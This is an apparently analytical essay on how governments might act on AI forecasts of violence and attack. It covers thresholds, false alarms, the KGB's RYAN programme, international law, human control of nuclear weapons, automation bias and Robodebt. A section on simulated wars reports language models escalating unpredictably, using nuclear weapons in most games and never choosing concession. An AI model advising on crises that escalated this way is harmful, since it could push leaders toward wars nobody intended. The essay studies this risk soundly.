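If an AI system updates its forecast every hour, random variation alone can also push a forecast over the threshold. Suppose its answers average 13% but typically vary by three percentage points between runs, with no change in the evidence. About a quarter of the answers will be above a 15% threshold. If the runs are independent, at least one of a day's 24 forecasts will almost certainly cross it, while the average of all 24 would do so only about once in 2,000 days. The rule should therefore use a daily average,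 with an exception for sudden news that a person has confirmed.

Families can't fly back and forth whenever the forecast moves by a point, so the deputies might bring them home at 15% and let them return only when the forecast has stayed below 10% for two weeks. Setting a lower threshold for reversing a step than for taking it avoids repeated changes, but it keeps some precautions in place longer than the basic formula would.

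Each step has an end date because emergency measures tend to continue after people forget why they began. To renew a step, the named official must write down the current forecast and the reason for renewing. The whole ladder expires on 30 November, when the deputies must reassess the costs and losses. Hoffman asks how Washington can make the Tiger Team's methods permanent so that each administration doesn't have to relearn them. A dated ladder is a modest start, because a new administration would inherit it in writing and could keep or replace it.

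### Automatic steps and compulsory meetings

Aid agencies have tested automatic triggers more thoroughly than security councils have. In July 2020 the UN's emergency fund released about $5.2 million for floods in Bangladesh based on forecasts. A forecast roughly ten days ahead put the agencies on alert, and a second, about five days ahead, triggered the aid. The World Food Programme sent around $53 each to more than 23,000 households.

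Ashley Pople and colleagues reported in 2021 that households that received the payments were 36% less likely to go a day without eating during the flood. Three months later, they were still eating better than similar households that had not been paid. The researchers did not assign the money at random, so other differences between the households may explain part of the gap. The result is still good evidence that a rule agreed in advance can get help to people quickly enough to matter.

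Automatic rules have also failed badly. African Risk Capacity, an insurance scheme of the African Union, at first refused to pay Malawi for the 2016 drought because its model estimated that about 20,000 people had been affected. The government's figure was around 6.5 million. Farmers had switched to a faster-growing maize than the model assumed. The scheme corrected the error and paid about $8 million, but months late. The insurance part of a World Bank pandemic fund never paid out for an Ebola outbreak that killed more than 2,000 people in Congo, because its rule also required at least 20 deaths in a second country. Both schemes failed because their rules didn't fit the disaster, not because of forecasting, since they used estimates or counts of harm that had already begun.

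Automatic triggers are better suited to floods than to politics. Engineers can test a rule against decades of river records, and the river doesn't respond to the forecast. If no flood comes, a payment still helps a poor household. A security council has few comparable cases, faces opponents who react to forecasts, and may do lasting damage by imposing sanctions in response to a false alarm.

On the ladder for X, the first two steps could be automatic because they are cheap, quiet and easy to reverse. For the rest, the forecast should trigger a meeting. This keeps human judgement in the process, but a meeting can easily end without a decision, as Israel's two discussions of Jericho Wall did in 2022. The committee should therefore have to meet within 48 hours, choose between taking the step, rejecting it and setting a date to reconsider, and record its reasons.

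Bringing the families home could have a stronger default, with the State Department starting after 48 hours unless the secretary of state stopped it in writing. The secretary could still refuse, but could no longer block the evacuation by failing to decide. Under NSPM-1 the chair controls the deputies' agenda, so the national security adviser would have to order in advance that a trigger puts its subject on the agenda. A president can ignore any of these rules, but has to do so deliberately, which is the main reason to have them.

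### False alarms and lost trust

Even a sensible threshold will produce many false alarms. If the deputies bring families home whenever the forecast reaches 15%, and it is about 15% each time, violence will follow only about one evacuation in seven. By the fourth summer without violence, staff may refuse to pack and the deputies may stop believing the office's forecasts.

Some evidence supports this worry. Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found in 2009 that tornadoes killed and injured more people in parts of the United States where a larger share of earlier warnings had been false. In May 1973 Israel put its army on a costly alert against an Egyptian attack that didn't come. Historians often cite this as one reason Israel's leaders were slow to mobilise before Egypt attacked that October.

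The deputies can include the damage in their sums. If each false alarm costs F in lost trust, the step is worth taking when:

p > (C + F) ÷ (L + F)

If C is $2 million, L is $20 million and F is $0.5 million, the threshold rises from 10% to about 12%. A larger F would raise it further and might justify a less visible step instead. Nobody can measure F precisely, but the formula keeps officials from treating the fear of embarrassment as an unlimited cost.

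Telling people the probability also seems to help. In an experiment that Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn published in 2015, participants decided whether to treat roads against ice. False alarms made them somewhat less willing to follow advice, but they followed the advice more often and made better decisions when it included a probability. An ambassador who tells families there is a 15% chance of serious violence can also tell them before they leave that they will probably return to a quiet city.

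### Forecasts that change what happens

Once a system leaves its shadow trial and officials begin acting on its forecasts, their precautions can make good forecasts look wrong. If officials respond to a forecast of a 40% chance of fighting in the capital and prevent the fighting, the forecast receives a Brier score of 0.16, the same as if the danger had never existed.

The office should record when each step began and ask the system for two forecasts, one assuming the government takes the step and one assuming it doesn't, although the office can score only the forecast that matches what the government did. Over many cases, it could also compare outcomes just above and just below a threshold. Countries with forecasts of 14% and 16% should face similar dangers, so if violence is much rarer among those at 16%, the step probably works. A single government may need decades to collect enough cases,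 which is a reason to share results with allies.

American intelligence releases before the invasion of Ukraine show how hard this can be to judge. In February 2022 officials said that Russia was preparing a staged video of a Ukrainian attack as a pretext for war. No such video is publicly known to have appeared. Russia may have dropped the plan because the United States exposed it, or the intelligence may have been mistaken.

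Forecasts can also cause harm. Corrado Scognamillo of the UN Development Programme told The Economist that predictions of unrest tempt some regimes to crack down before anything has happened. Forecasts may also draw unwelcome attention to people they identify as vulnerable. The International Organization for Migration published its forecast of displacement in Somalia with less geographical detail than it had available. This makes the forecast less useful both to militias looking for displaced people and to local aid workers.

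Visible precautions can have similar effects. In January 2022 Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, complained that foreign warnings of an imminent invasion were spreading panic and hurting the economy. If Washington flew families out of X, depositors might rush to withdraw their money and officers might conclude that the president was about to lose power.

The deputies can test whether this danger outweighs the benefit. The step that costs $2 million would prevent a $20 million loss half the time. At a forecast of 30%, doing nothing costs $6 million on average. Taking the step costs $5 million on average ($2 million plus 30% of the remaining $10 million loss), so it is worthwhile. If taking it alarms people enough to raise the probability to 45%, its average cost rises to $6.5 million, which is more than doing nothing would have cost, and the deputies should look for a less conspicuous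 step.

That is another reason to put quiet steps low on the ladder. Reserving aircraft in another country attracts much less attention than flying diplomats' children out. But secrecy also keeps the warning from people in X who could use it. The deputies may sometimes publish a forecast to change the outcome, as Washington tried to do with Russia. They should then judge the publication as a policy and not expect the forecast to come true.

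### Officials who game the threshold

Once a forecast of 15% is enough to bring families home, people will have reasons to prefer 14% or 16%. Without falsifying anything, an ambassador who fears insulting X's government might ask the office to narrow the definition of political violence, and a department that wants sanctions might rerun the system with alarming documents until the forecast passes 40%.

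Governments already resist official thresholds when crossing them would be embarrassing. In December 2024 Sudan's government withdrew from the international system that classifies hunger crises, just before the system's experts reported that famine had spread to five areas. A famine declaration brings attention and pressure, though it does not automatically release aid.

The office can set the question, the model and the permitted sources when the deputies approve the ladder, and it can log every run after that. Any later change would need a written reason and a second forecast under the old rules, to show how much the change moved the number. The people who run the system should not work for the department that wants the step taken. An outside reviewer could also look for forecasts that cluster just below a threshold. If a 15% forecast triggers a meeting, and the office has issued 14% thirty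 times in a year and 15% only twice, someone has probably been keeping forecasts low to avoid the meeting.

Using a band instead of a single threshold would further reduce the incentive to adjust the forecast. Any forecast between 12% and 18% could require the secretary of state to review the evacuation, so moving the figure from 15% to 14% would change nothing. People could still argue over whether a forecast should be above or below 12%, but less would depend on the answer because crossing that line would only trigger a review.

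Foreign governments can also game a threshold. If X's generals learned that troop movements near the capital would make American families leave, they could move troops every few months until Washington stopped responding. The exact thresholds should therefore stay secret, and the office should check whether a rise in the forecast depends on signs that the generals could easily stage. Real preparations for an attack usually include expensive or risky steps, such as moving ammunition and medical supplies, that a government only pretending to prepare would rather avoid.

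## Forecasts of attack, pre-emption and escalation

The steps planned for country X could waste money or cause offence, but none of them involved force. A forecast of attack is more dangerous because a government might believe it and strike first. If the forecast is wrong, the government will have started a war with a country that was not going to attack.

In the 1970s the Soviet security service, the KGB, developed a computer model to warn of an American nuclear attack, and from 1981 its officers abroad looked for signs that one was coming. The KGB called this large programme RYAN, or VRYAN, from the Russian for "surprise nuclear missile attack".

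### What RYAN measured

*The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a secret review by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, is the fullest official American account. The National Security Archive (2015), a research group at George Washington University, published it after a 12-year fight for its release.

The model went into use in 1979. It held 40,000 weighted pieces of data, and about 200 KGB employees supplied new figures, including secret ones on the Soviet budget and currency reserves. Its designers reportedly chose the factors they thought had decided the Second World War. They set the combined military, economic and political power of the United States at 100 and scored the Soviet Union against it. The KGB's experts considered their country safe at 60 and would have preferred 70. By 1984 the score had fallen to 45, and they regarded anything below 40 as dangerously inferior. The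 Politburo, the Soviet Union's top leadership, reportedly received the results monthly.

The model was meant to warn of war, but it measured the balance of power rather than the chance of war. KGB analysts assumed that the United States might attack if it became sufficiently superior. More data on budgets and missiles could not test that assumption, and the best available evidence was against it, since the United States had been the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949 and had not attacked the Soviet Union. A score of 45 also had no deadline or criteria for judging it, so nobody could have shown that it was wrong.

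It is unclear how much the model influenced Soviet leaders. A partly censored passage in the board's report contains the claim that the Soviet Union would attack within weeks if the score fell below 40. But the board found no sign that the model was linked to military plans. It suspected that the leaders, nearly all of whom had trained as engineers, found a scientific-looking score persuasive.

### How the KGB's orders produced alarming reports

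The KGB gave the planners of the agents' programme until November 1981 to prepare their first instructions, although they protested that they needed more time. Some of the indicators they chose were sensible, such as NATO's preparations for deciding to use nuclear weapons. Others, such as flows of gold on Wall Street and movements of expensive jewellery and rare paintings, can change for many reasons unrelated to war.

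In February 1983 headquarters told its offices in NATO countries to report every fortnight, whether or not they had learned anything new. A diligent officer could nearly always find something to report. If an officer watches 100 indicators, and each looks unusual in one fortnight out of 20, about five will look unusual in an ordinary fortnight. An AI system that checks thousands of indicators every hour will produce many more false signs, unless somebody first records how each indicator normally behaves.

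According to the board, none of the political officers working on RYAN in London believed an attack was near. Two of them told their chief that Moscow was mistaken. They thought their office might be partly to blame, because it had sent alarmist reports to satisfy Moscow's demands. Headquarters could have mistaken those reports for independent confirmation of its fears, although its own orders had produced them.

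*A Cold War Conundrum*, a CIA history, also reports that the KGB abandoned proper tradecraft in collecting these warnings and relied heavily on East German intelligence. Memories of Hitler's surprise attack in 1941 influenced the programme too, so one terrible precedent may have counted for more than the base rate of surprise attacks.

### How near war came in 1983

From 7 to 11 November 1983, NATO held Able Archer, an annual exercise in the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. That year it tested new procedures and simulated a move through several stages of alert. The Soviet response was unusually large. The board lists more than 36 intelligence flights, the movement of nuclear weapons by helicopter to the units that would use them, and a week-long halt to most other flying, probably to keep aircraft available for combat. The alert had apparently ended by 11 November.

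The board concluded that the United States might inadvertently have put its relations with the Soviet Union "on a hair trigger". The board had little doubt that the Soviets were worried, but found it hard to tell how worried. American intelligence had detected no large-scale preparations for war by the Soviet Union and its allies.

Others doubt that war was near. CIA analysts concluded in December 1983, in a document since published by the National Security Archive, that Moscow was "playing up" the danger and did not expect a confrontation soon. The historian Simon Miles argued in 2020, from archives in former Warsaw Pact countries, that RYAN was nowhere near operational at the time and that the Pact's observers watched Able Archer calmly. The two accounts may be partly compatible. The KGB could have had a working model without a working warning system, and air force commanders could have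 prepared for an attack that their leaders thought unlikely.

In March 1984, Ronald Reagan asked his ambassador in Moscow whether Soviet leaders really feared the United States or were just making propaganda. The National Security Archive answers "both", which seems the fairest reading. The episode is weak evidence that a forecasting system nearly caused a nuclear war, though it supports much more strongly the idea that a warning programme can itself create alarm.

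American analysts made a different mistake. In two 1984 estimates, they said they believed "strongly" that Soviet leaders saw no genuine danger of imminent conflict. The board thought the evidence did not justify such confidence. It wanted analysts to set out each plausible explanation and estimate both how likely it was to be correct and how much harm would follow if the United States wrongly rejected it. Analysts could reasonably have thought that propaganda was the most likely explanation, but even a 15% chance that the fear was real would have justified the small effort of changing the next exercise. The officers in charge of Able Archer had wisely done nothing in response to the Soviet alert, but they had acted on instinct because nobody had told them what the alert might mean.

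### Whether AI would make a crisis worse

Erskine and Miller (2026), in *Computer says, "war"*, expect AI to affect decisions to go to war in two ways. Governments could let automated defences respond to an attack without waiting for a person, for example in cyberspace or between underwater drones. Leaders could also decide themselves but rely on a system's predictions and recommendations. They call the more direct use of AI in these decisions "imminent and inevitable", which is a stronger claim than their evidence supports, and they acknowledge elsewhere that the prospect remains speculative. The Chinese ship incident does suggest that AI has begun to influence these decisions indirectly.

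Leaders try to deter an adversary on the assumption that people with human fears will interpret the signals they send. Erskine and Miller's most persuasive concern is that these signals may fail if a machine interprets them instead, or if its interpretation dominates the discussion. They describe a scenario by the lawyer Ashley Deeks in which an underwater drone does not recognise a warning shot as a warning.

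Some scholars of nuclear strategy object more broadly to generative AI. Planners have traditionally written scenarios to explore what might happen, without claiming that any was likely. A generative system can write a vivid scenario, attach a probability to it and recommend a response in one document. Leaders may then treat the scenario as a prediction and the recommended response as the only sensible one. If a system keeps producing scenarios that end in nuclear war, planners may come to treat nuclear war as a normal assumption. Leaders also have less room to bargain with an adversary once everyone believes that it has already decided to attack.

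A system can also confidently label an attack as escalation when the attacker is showing restraint. After American air strikes in June 2025, Iran fired missiles at an American base in Qatar, but it gave notice first and killed nobody. A system that mainly counted missiles might have classified this as escalation, but many officials took it as a sign that Iran wanted to stop.

Two forecasting systems could even alarm each other. Suppose that each of two rivals has a system that starts with a 10% chance of attack. When one side's forecast rises, that side takes precautions, which the other side's system counts as preparations for war. If each system adds half of the other side's figure to its own, then:

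forecast = 10% + 0.5 × rival's forecast

Suppose two rival governments each use an AI system to forecast an attack by the other. Each system starts at 10% and adds half of the other side's forecast, because a government that expects an attack takes precautions that can look like preparations for one. Both forecasts settle at 20%. If each system instead adds 80% of the other side's forecast, both settle at 50%, although neither government has changed its intentions. Real systems would not follow so simple a rule, but an office can check for the effect by rerunning a forecast without any enemy movements that began in response to its own government's precautions.

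The opposing argument is that better forecasts would prevent accidental wars, and the events of 1983 also support it. American analysts failed to foresee that the Able Archer exercise might frighten Moscow. A system used to predict how Soviet commanders would interpret each stage might have revealed that possibility in time to change the plan. On 26 September that year, Soviet satellites wrongly indicated that the United States had launched five missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported it as a false alarm, partly because he thought a real attack would involve many more. The error is usually attributed to sunlight reflecting off clouds, and software that could recognise this would have made his decision much easier.

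Earlier warning also gives diplomats more time, as it did in the three months before Russia invaded Ukraine. Marcus Holmes and Nicholas Wheeler argued in 2024 that AI could help leaders see a crisis from an adversary's point of view. Erskine and Miller accept that AI may have stabilising effects, but point out that better surveillance could also help a country find its rival's mobile missiles and submarines. A rival that fears losing its nuclear weapons has a reason to use them early.

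Both cases rest largely on reasoning and a few historical examples. How forecasts affect the risk of escalation probably depends on which questions governments ask. If officials have a forecast of how an adversary will interpret a military exercise, they can change the exercise, whereas a forecast that the adversary will attack may only add to the pressure to strike first.

### Language models in simulated wars

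In 2024 Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues tested five language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, in simulated international conflicts. In each simulation, copies of one model led eight imaginary countries for 14 simulated days. All five models escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and some runs ended in nuclear strikes. A version of GPT-4 without the usual safety training was the most erratic.

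Max Lamparth and colleagues compared language models with 214 national security experts that year, using a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models' choices broadly resembled the experts' but could be more aggressive. The models also simulated different personalities badly, and instructions describing the players as pacifists or aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference.

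Those models are now several generations old. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) used GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, though these have successors too. The models played the leaders of rival nuclear superpowers in 21 two-player games, with crises over issues such as alliances, resources and regime survival. On each turn, both players predicted the other's move, announced what they intended to do and then acted simultaneously, with the option of departing from what they had announced. Their options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. To simulate accidents, the software occasionally replaced a player's choice with a more violent one without telling the opponent.

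| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons or went further | Threatened strategic nuclear strikes or went further | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% of games | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Gemini deliberately chose all-out nuclear war once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because a simulated accident escalated an already extreme choice. In 329 turns, no model selected any of the eight options for making concessions or surrendering. Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of the 268 nuclear threats and strikes for which Payne could observe a response.

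GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons in 17% of games without a deadline and lost every contest against the other two models. When it faced a deadline, it used them in every game and won 75% of its contests. Payne warns that the deadlines belonged to particular scenarios, so he can't fully separate their effect from that of the scenarios' other features. Even so, a model that seems cautious in one test may not be cautious under different conditions.

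Each model played only 14 times, counting a game against itself as two, so Claude's record of no all-out nuclear wars is statistically compatible with a true rate as high as about 19%.

The game also encouraged aggression. The instructions described one leader as tolerant of risk, and one scenario described a rising power whose opportunity might not come again. A model may escalate because escalation is a likely continuation of such a story. Payne had no human players in the same games for comparison. Reid Pauly, who studied the records of American war games from the Cold War, found in 2018 that the officials and experts who played were reluctant to use nuclear weapons.

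Playing a president is also a different task from advising one. In 2025 a team led by Benjamin Jensen at CSIS tested seven models on 400 short foreign policy scenarios, and an earlier version of Claude was among the more restrained. Differences in task, instructions and model version could all explain why Claude was much more aggressive in Payne's games. A single test is therefore poor evidence of how hawkish or cautious a model will be as an adviser.

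Such games are more useful for finding out what changes a model's advice. Before approving an assistant for use in crises, the testing office could have it advise on the same crisis with and without a deadline, and with concessions described first in neutral terms and then in unflattering ones. If its recommendation changes from talks to air strikes between these versions, the office should not approve it for decisions about force. To learn how the assistant affects leaders, researchers would have to randomly assign teams of officials to play with or without it. The officials would know that nobody could die, so the experiment could only suggest how they would behave in a real crisis.

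### Imminence in international law

The United Nations Charter prohibits the use of force but preserves a state's right to defend itself "if an armed attack occurs". Lawyers disagree about whether a state may act before the attack. Those who would allow this usually start with the case of the *Caroline*, a steamer that had been supplying Canadian rebels. British forces destroyed it in American territory in 1837. Daniel Webster, the American secretary of state, demanded that Britain show a need for self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". Any force must also be proportionate to the threat.

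Some governments interpret imminence more broadly. In 2017 Britain's attorney general, Jeremy Wright, endorsed a list of factors for judging it, drawn up by Daniel Bethlehem, a former legal adviser to the Foreign Office. The probability of an attack is only one of them. The others include how soon the attack might come, how large it might be, whether it belongs to a continuing pattern of attacks, and whether there will be another chance to stop it.

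Suppose a system gives a 90% chance that a country will attack within a year. If the risk is spread evenly, the chance of an attack in any particular week is only about 4%, and there may be months in which to negotiate, seek help from allies or strengthen defences. A 90% chance of attack within 48 hours would be much closer to an imminent threat. But a forecast based on patterns in past wars would be weaker evidence than intercepted orders and fuelled missiles, and it would not show that this adversary had decided to attack or that only force could stop it.

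Governments have faced criticism for acting too early. In 1981, the UN Security Council unanimously condemned Israel's bombing of Iraq's Osirak reactor, which was meant to prevent the reactor from being used for nuclear weapons. In the *Oil Platforms* case in 2003, the International Court of Justice rejected an American claim of self-defence, partly because there was insufficient evidence that Iran had fired a missile that hit a ship. A government relying on a forecast would have to justify force against an attack that had not happened, which is presumably harder. Donald Trump's opinion that Iran was going to attack first would need similar evidence.

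The law is less clear about machine error. In work described by Erskine and Miller, Deeks asks how much care a state must take to avoid responsibility if its autonomous system wrongly starts a war because it is faulty, because an adversary has corrupted it, or while it is competing with another system. A government that had used a system that it had never tested, or one with a poor record, would surely find it hard to claim that it had been careful.

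### Safeguards before using force

The action threshold, p > C ÷ L, shows why a first strike needs so much evidence. Here p is the probability that the enemy will attack, C is the harm from a war the government starts, and L is the harm from a war the enemy starts. A first strike turns a possible war into a certain one, so if striking first would reduce the harm by a tenth, C is 0.9 × L and the threshold is 90%. No system has forecast enough wars to show that its 90% warnings of attack are reliable.

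A council could therefore agree in advance on what it requires before each kind of step. The times below are only illustrative.

| Step | Evidence | Minimum time | Contact with the adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collect more intelligence | A forecast is enough | None | None |
| Strengthen air defences or postpone an exercise | A forecast, with its main evidence checked by a person | One hour | Explain any visible step |
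| Move strike forces closer | Also a source that does not depend on AI | 12 hours | Direct contact first, where possible |
| Use force before an attack | Direct evidence of a decision and preparations to attack, plus legal advice | 24 hours | A serious attempt to stop the attack by other means |

The source that doesn't depend on AI might be a photograph that an analyst has examined or a report from an agent who didn't know about the forecast. A second chatbot's summary of that report would not count. Officials should also ask why the agent sent the report, because it would be weaker confirmation if headquarters had demanded signs of an attack, as the KGB did.

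The minimum times are meant to keep officials from rushing a decision to meet a false deadline. The chair should ask who set any deadline and what evidence supports it. If an attack may be only hours away, the government can still disperse its aircraft, shelter its people and prepare its defences without striking first. The minimum times could leave a country worse off if its forces could not survive a first strike, so making those forces harder to destroy may be the best way to gain time for a decision.

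Missiles already in flight require a separate procedure, because nobody can wait 24 hours to respond to them. The board estimated that Soviet leaders might have had no more than ten minutes to decide after confirming an attack. A forecast can distort that decision. Suppose a radar alarm is 100 times more likely during a real attack than at other times. If officers had put the chance of attack at one in 100,000 before the alarm, it raises their estimate to about 0.1%. If a faulty forecast had led them to put the chance at 1%, the same alarm raises it to about 50%. Warning officers should therefore know which evidence a forecast used, and should not treat it as a second alarm.

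Governments should take reversible steps first, but even these can frighten an adversary. An order to load bombs onto aircraft is easy to cancel, but until it is cancelled it looks like preparation for an attack. In November 1983, the Soviet air force could have cancelled its alert at any time, but NATO commanders could not know whether it would. Moving aircraft away from a border or postponing an exercise is usually less alarming.

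Contact with the adversary can provide evidence as well as reassurance. A government might say that it has seen a particular troop movement, describe its own precautions and ask for an explanation. It doesn't have to disclose the forecast or how it learned of the movement. The adversary may lie, but officials can then watch whether the troops leave or more arrive. Both sides should test the communication line in peacetime, with staff who know whom to call.

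### Human control of nuclear weapons

Governments have come closest to agreement about AI's role in the decision to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control that decision. Erskine and Miller also list a similar pledge that Britain, France and the United States made in 2022, and a 2024 document from an international summit in Seoul that called for human control. The Seoul document had the support of 61 countries, but China did not endorse it.

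The understanding between Biden and Xi is a political statement, not a treaty. It doesn't define control or provide for inspections, and Biden left office two months later, so its effect depends on how far Trump and Xi choose to honour it. A US defence law from December 2024 provides firmer support because it remains in force until Congress changes it. The law makes it national policy that AI should not weaken the requirement for human action in carrying out a president's nuclear decisions.

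People made every decision in RYAN, so human control would not have solved its main problem. They relied on a score whose central assumption they had not tested, and on reports that their own orders had encouraged. Erskine and Miller similarly worry that a leader may formally make the decision but only endorse an answer that nobody in the room can check. They add that different agencies may bring the leader conflicting answers from different AI systems during a crisis.

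American guidance from 2024 goes further than the understanding with China. It commits the government to keeping a person involved in all actions "critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. The word "informing" could cover a forecast of attack, but an analyst might satisfy the wording just by clicking to approve the forecast. A stricter rule would forbid any change in nuclear alert levels based on a forecast alone and require a named officer to examine the underlying evidence before the forecast reached the president.

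## Keeping named people answerable

Assigning a named officer to check a forecast does little good if that officer has only ten minutes, can't see the documents and has no practical way to refuse. The political scientist Mark Bovens described accountability in 2007 as a relationship in which a person must explain and justify their conduct to a body that can question them, judge the answer and impose consequences. For a decision based on an AI-generated prediction to be accountable in this sense, a named official must make the decision, have enough information to judge the prediction, and be able to refuse to act on it. Someone must also record the reasons at the time, and a body outside the official's chain of command must be able to demand an explanation.

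### How a machine weakens each condition

It is hard to say who decided that the Chinese ship was carrying nuclear components. An analyst asked a chatbot, somebody released the report and commanders believed it. A company had built the chatbot, and an official had presumably allowed its use. Each of them could describe their own part as routine. An agency therefore has to name who is responsible before the work starts, because few people will accept responsibility afterwards.

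That person then needs a provenance record showing which documents and checks a forecast rests on, because a commander cannot judge a figure such as "85%" without one. Officials are also often less free to reject a forecast than they appear, because accepting it is usually safer for their careers, even when the forecast is poor. An official who rejects a forecast of attack will be asked why they ignored the warning if the attack comes, whereas one who accepts a forecast that turns out to be wrong can point to the system's good record.

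Records can disappear when a chatbot deletes old conversations, and if a supplier retires a model, nobody can ask it the same question again. An outside inspector may receive all the paperwork but have no access to the model, or no staff able to test it.

In *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, Caputo (2026) distinguishes the reasons for a decision from who is responsible for it. Outsiders need to know both, but a government can provide one without the other. A president who decides everything alone is easy to identify but may give no reasons, while a well-documented AI system may provide pages of reasons even though no person is responsible for the decision. Erskine and Miller worry that leaders who think of a system as a reasoning agent may treat it as the responsible party and so let themselves "off the moral hook".

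The opposite danger is blaming somebody who had little control. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish called such a person a "moral crumple zone" in 2019. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, but here the nearest human takes the blame, which protects the reputation of the machine and its owners. One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve stuck open and cooling water escaped, but a light on the control panel showed only that the system had sent the signal to close the valve. Thinking the valve had closed, the operators cut the flow of emergency cooling water. This was a serious mistake, but the panel's designers had made it an easy one to make.

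It is fair to hold a named person responsible only if they could have changed the outcome with the time, information and authority they had. If they could not, the inquiry should turn to whoever withheld those things. For country X, the head of the forecasting office would answer for approving the system, the analyst for the question and the evidence, and the secretary of state for what the government did. Anyone who sets an impossible deadline should answer for that too.

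Adding more signatures is no substitute. Suppose one careful reviewer has a 60% chance of catching an error, and therefore misses it 40% of the time. Four reviewers who each assume that the others have checked might have only a 15% chance each. The chance that all four miss the error is:

0.85⁴ ≈ 52%

The four signatures would give less protection than the single careful one, and afterwards it would be harder to say whose failure it was.

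### Experiments on automation bias

In 2024, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn published the largest test of automation bias in a security setting. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Britain, to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. Participants gave an answer, received advice from what they believed was a human analyst or an AI system, and could then change their answer. They were given differing descriptions of how well the source of the advice had performed or trained.

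People with the least knowledge and experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little more were the most likely to defer to it too much, and this tendency levelled off among those who knew the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overrate their understanding. Participants also relied more on advice when the task was harder and when the adviser sounded more competent.

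The result is a reason to test officials' behaviour after training instead of assuming it has improved. It does not show that a short course on AI makes officials worse, because the study compared different people and trained none of them. The participants were also members of the public, with no career at stake and no colleague to consult.

A small trial with doctors suggests that training may not be enough to stop people from following wrong AI advice. Qazi and colleagues reported in 2025 on 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all taken a course in using AI. The physicians diagnosed cases with advice from a language model, which they were free to ignore. Those whose advice had errors planted in half of the cases scored about 73%, compared with about 85% for those whose advice had none.

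In 2024, Colin Holbrook and colleagues tested a decision closer to war. Participants looked briefly at images and chose whether to fire on a target that might be an enemy or a civilian. A robot then gave its opinion. It disagreed at random, but participants reversed their decision in most of those cases and became much less accurate. They had only glimpsed each image, so some doubt was reasonable. An official with hours and a file of documents should do better, but a commander in a hurry may be closer to the position of Holbrook's participants.

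In two experiments that Ujué Agudo and colleagues published in 2024, people judged defendants in invented criminal cases with help from a supposed AI system. Wrong advice harmed their judgments more when they saw it before making their own. This gives some support to having deputies write down their estimates before they see the forecast.

More accurate AI systems can make their users less careful. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua had 181 professional recruiters assess job applications with AI systems of differing quality. Recruiters with the better system put in less effort and made less accurate assessments than those with a worse one. If the same applies to forecasts, officials will check a system least carefully once they have come to trust it, which is when its rare mistakes can do the most harm.

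### Robodebt

Between 2015 and 2019 Australia's government used an automated scheme, known as Robodebt, to recover welfare payments that it believed people had received by misreporting their income. The scheme inferred how much each person had earned in each fortnight, and the government treated this inference as a debt. Robodebt didn't use AI or make forecasts.

Tax office records showed people's annual income, but benefits depended on fortnightly income, so the scheme divided the annual figure by 26. For example, someone might earn A$2,000 a fortnight for the first half of a year, then lose the job and correctly claim benefits. The scheme would divide the annual income of A$26,000 evenly and count A$1,000 of earnings in every fortnight, including the 13 without work. The benefits would then look like overpayments. The person would receive a letter and have to disprove the debt, often with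 payslips from years before.

Officials had previously investigated such discrepancies themselves and often contacted the employer. Removing most of that work let the government increase its caseload from about 20,000 a year to as many as 20,000 a week. By the time the court cases ended, the government had wrongly demanded more than A$1.7 billion from some 433,000 people and collected about A$750 million of it. Several families told a royal commission that the debts had contributed to a relative's suicide.

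Lawyers in the social services department had advised in 2014 that the law did not allow this kind of averaging. An early brief to the minister, Scott Morrison, indicated that the plan would need new legislation, but the proposal that went to cabinet in 2015 implied that it would not. Catherine Holmes, the judge who led the royal commission, found that Morrison had allowed cabinet to be misled because he did not ask why the advice had changed. Morrison rejected the finding and said he had relied on his department. Holmes also found that Kathryn Campbell, who ran the department that operated the scheme, knew the proposal was misleading and did not correct it.

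The bodies that should have caught the problem depended on those same departments. When the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, looked into the scheme in 2017, officials gave his office misleading information about the scheme's legal basis. Some members of the appeals tribunal ruled against averaging. Because the government did not appeal, no judgment was published, and other people with debts never learned of the rulings. In 2018 a private law firm sent the department draft advice that the practice was probably unlawful, and officials left it as a draft. The government conceded the point only in November 2019, in a court case that Deanna Amato had brought.

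In her July 2023 report, Holmes recommended that Australia consider a common legal framework for automated decisions, with a clear route to review, explanations in plain language and independent experts able to examine the rules and algorithms. She also wanted a body to monitor and audit automated decisions, and a legal duty on department heads to help the Ombudsman. The government accepted her formal recommendations, some only in principle. It rejected her separate suggestion to end the automatic exemption of cabinet papers from freedom of information law, a change that would have made a misleading proposal easier to find.

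Individual consequences came slowly. In 2024 a public service inquiry found that 12 current and former officials, including two former department heads, had breached the code of conduct. Most had left, so few penalties were available.

The fault in Robodebt was simple enough to find with a calculator, so an explainable model would not have prevented it. Officials had an explanation but chose not to show it to the person who had to decide. The scheme's victims could at least complain, appeal and go to court. A family that stays in country X because of a secret forecast won't know the forecast existed, so records and outside inspectors matter more here than in welfare cases.

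### The rules as of October 2026

Most official rules on AI cover either weapons or decisions about individual citizens. Forecasts for ministers belong to neither group.

| Rule | Status | What it means for a forecast |
|---|---|---|
| US National Security Memorandum 25 and its framework (October 2024) | Revoked | Covered AI that served as the main basis for some serious national security decisions |
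| US Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons (2023 version) | In force in early 2026 | Covers weapons, not advice about whether to use them |
| Pentagon AI strategy (January 2026) | In force | Promotes faster use, with no standard for citing or checking predictions |
| US memorandum M-25-21, for civilian agencies (April 2025) | In force | Excludes national security systems |
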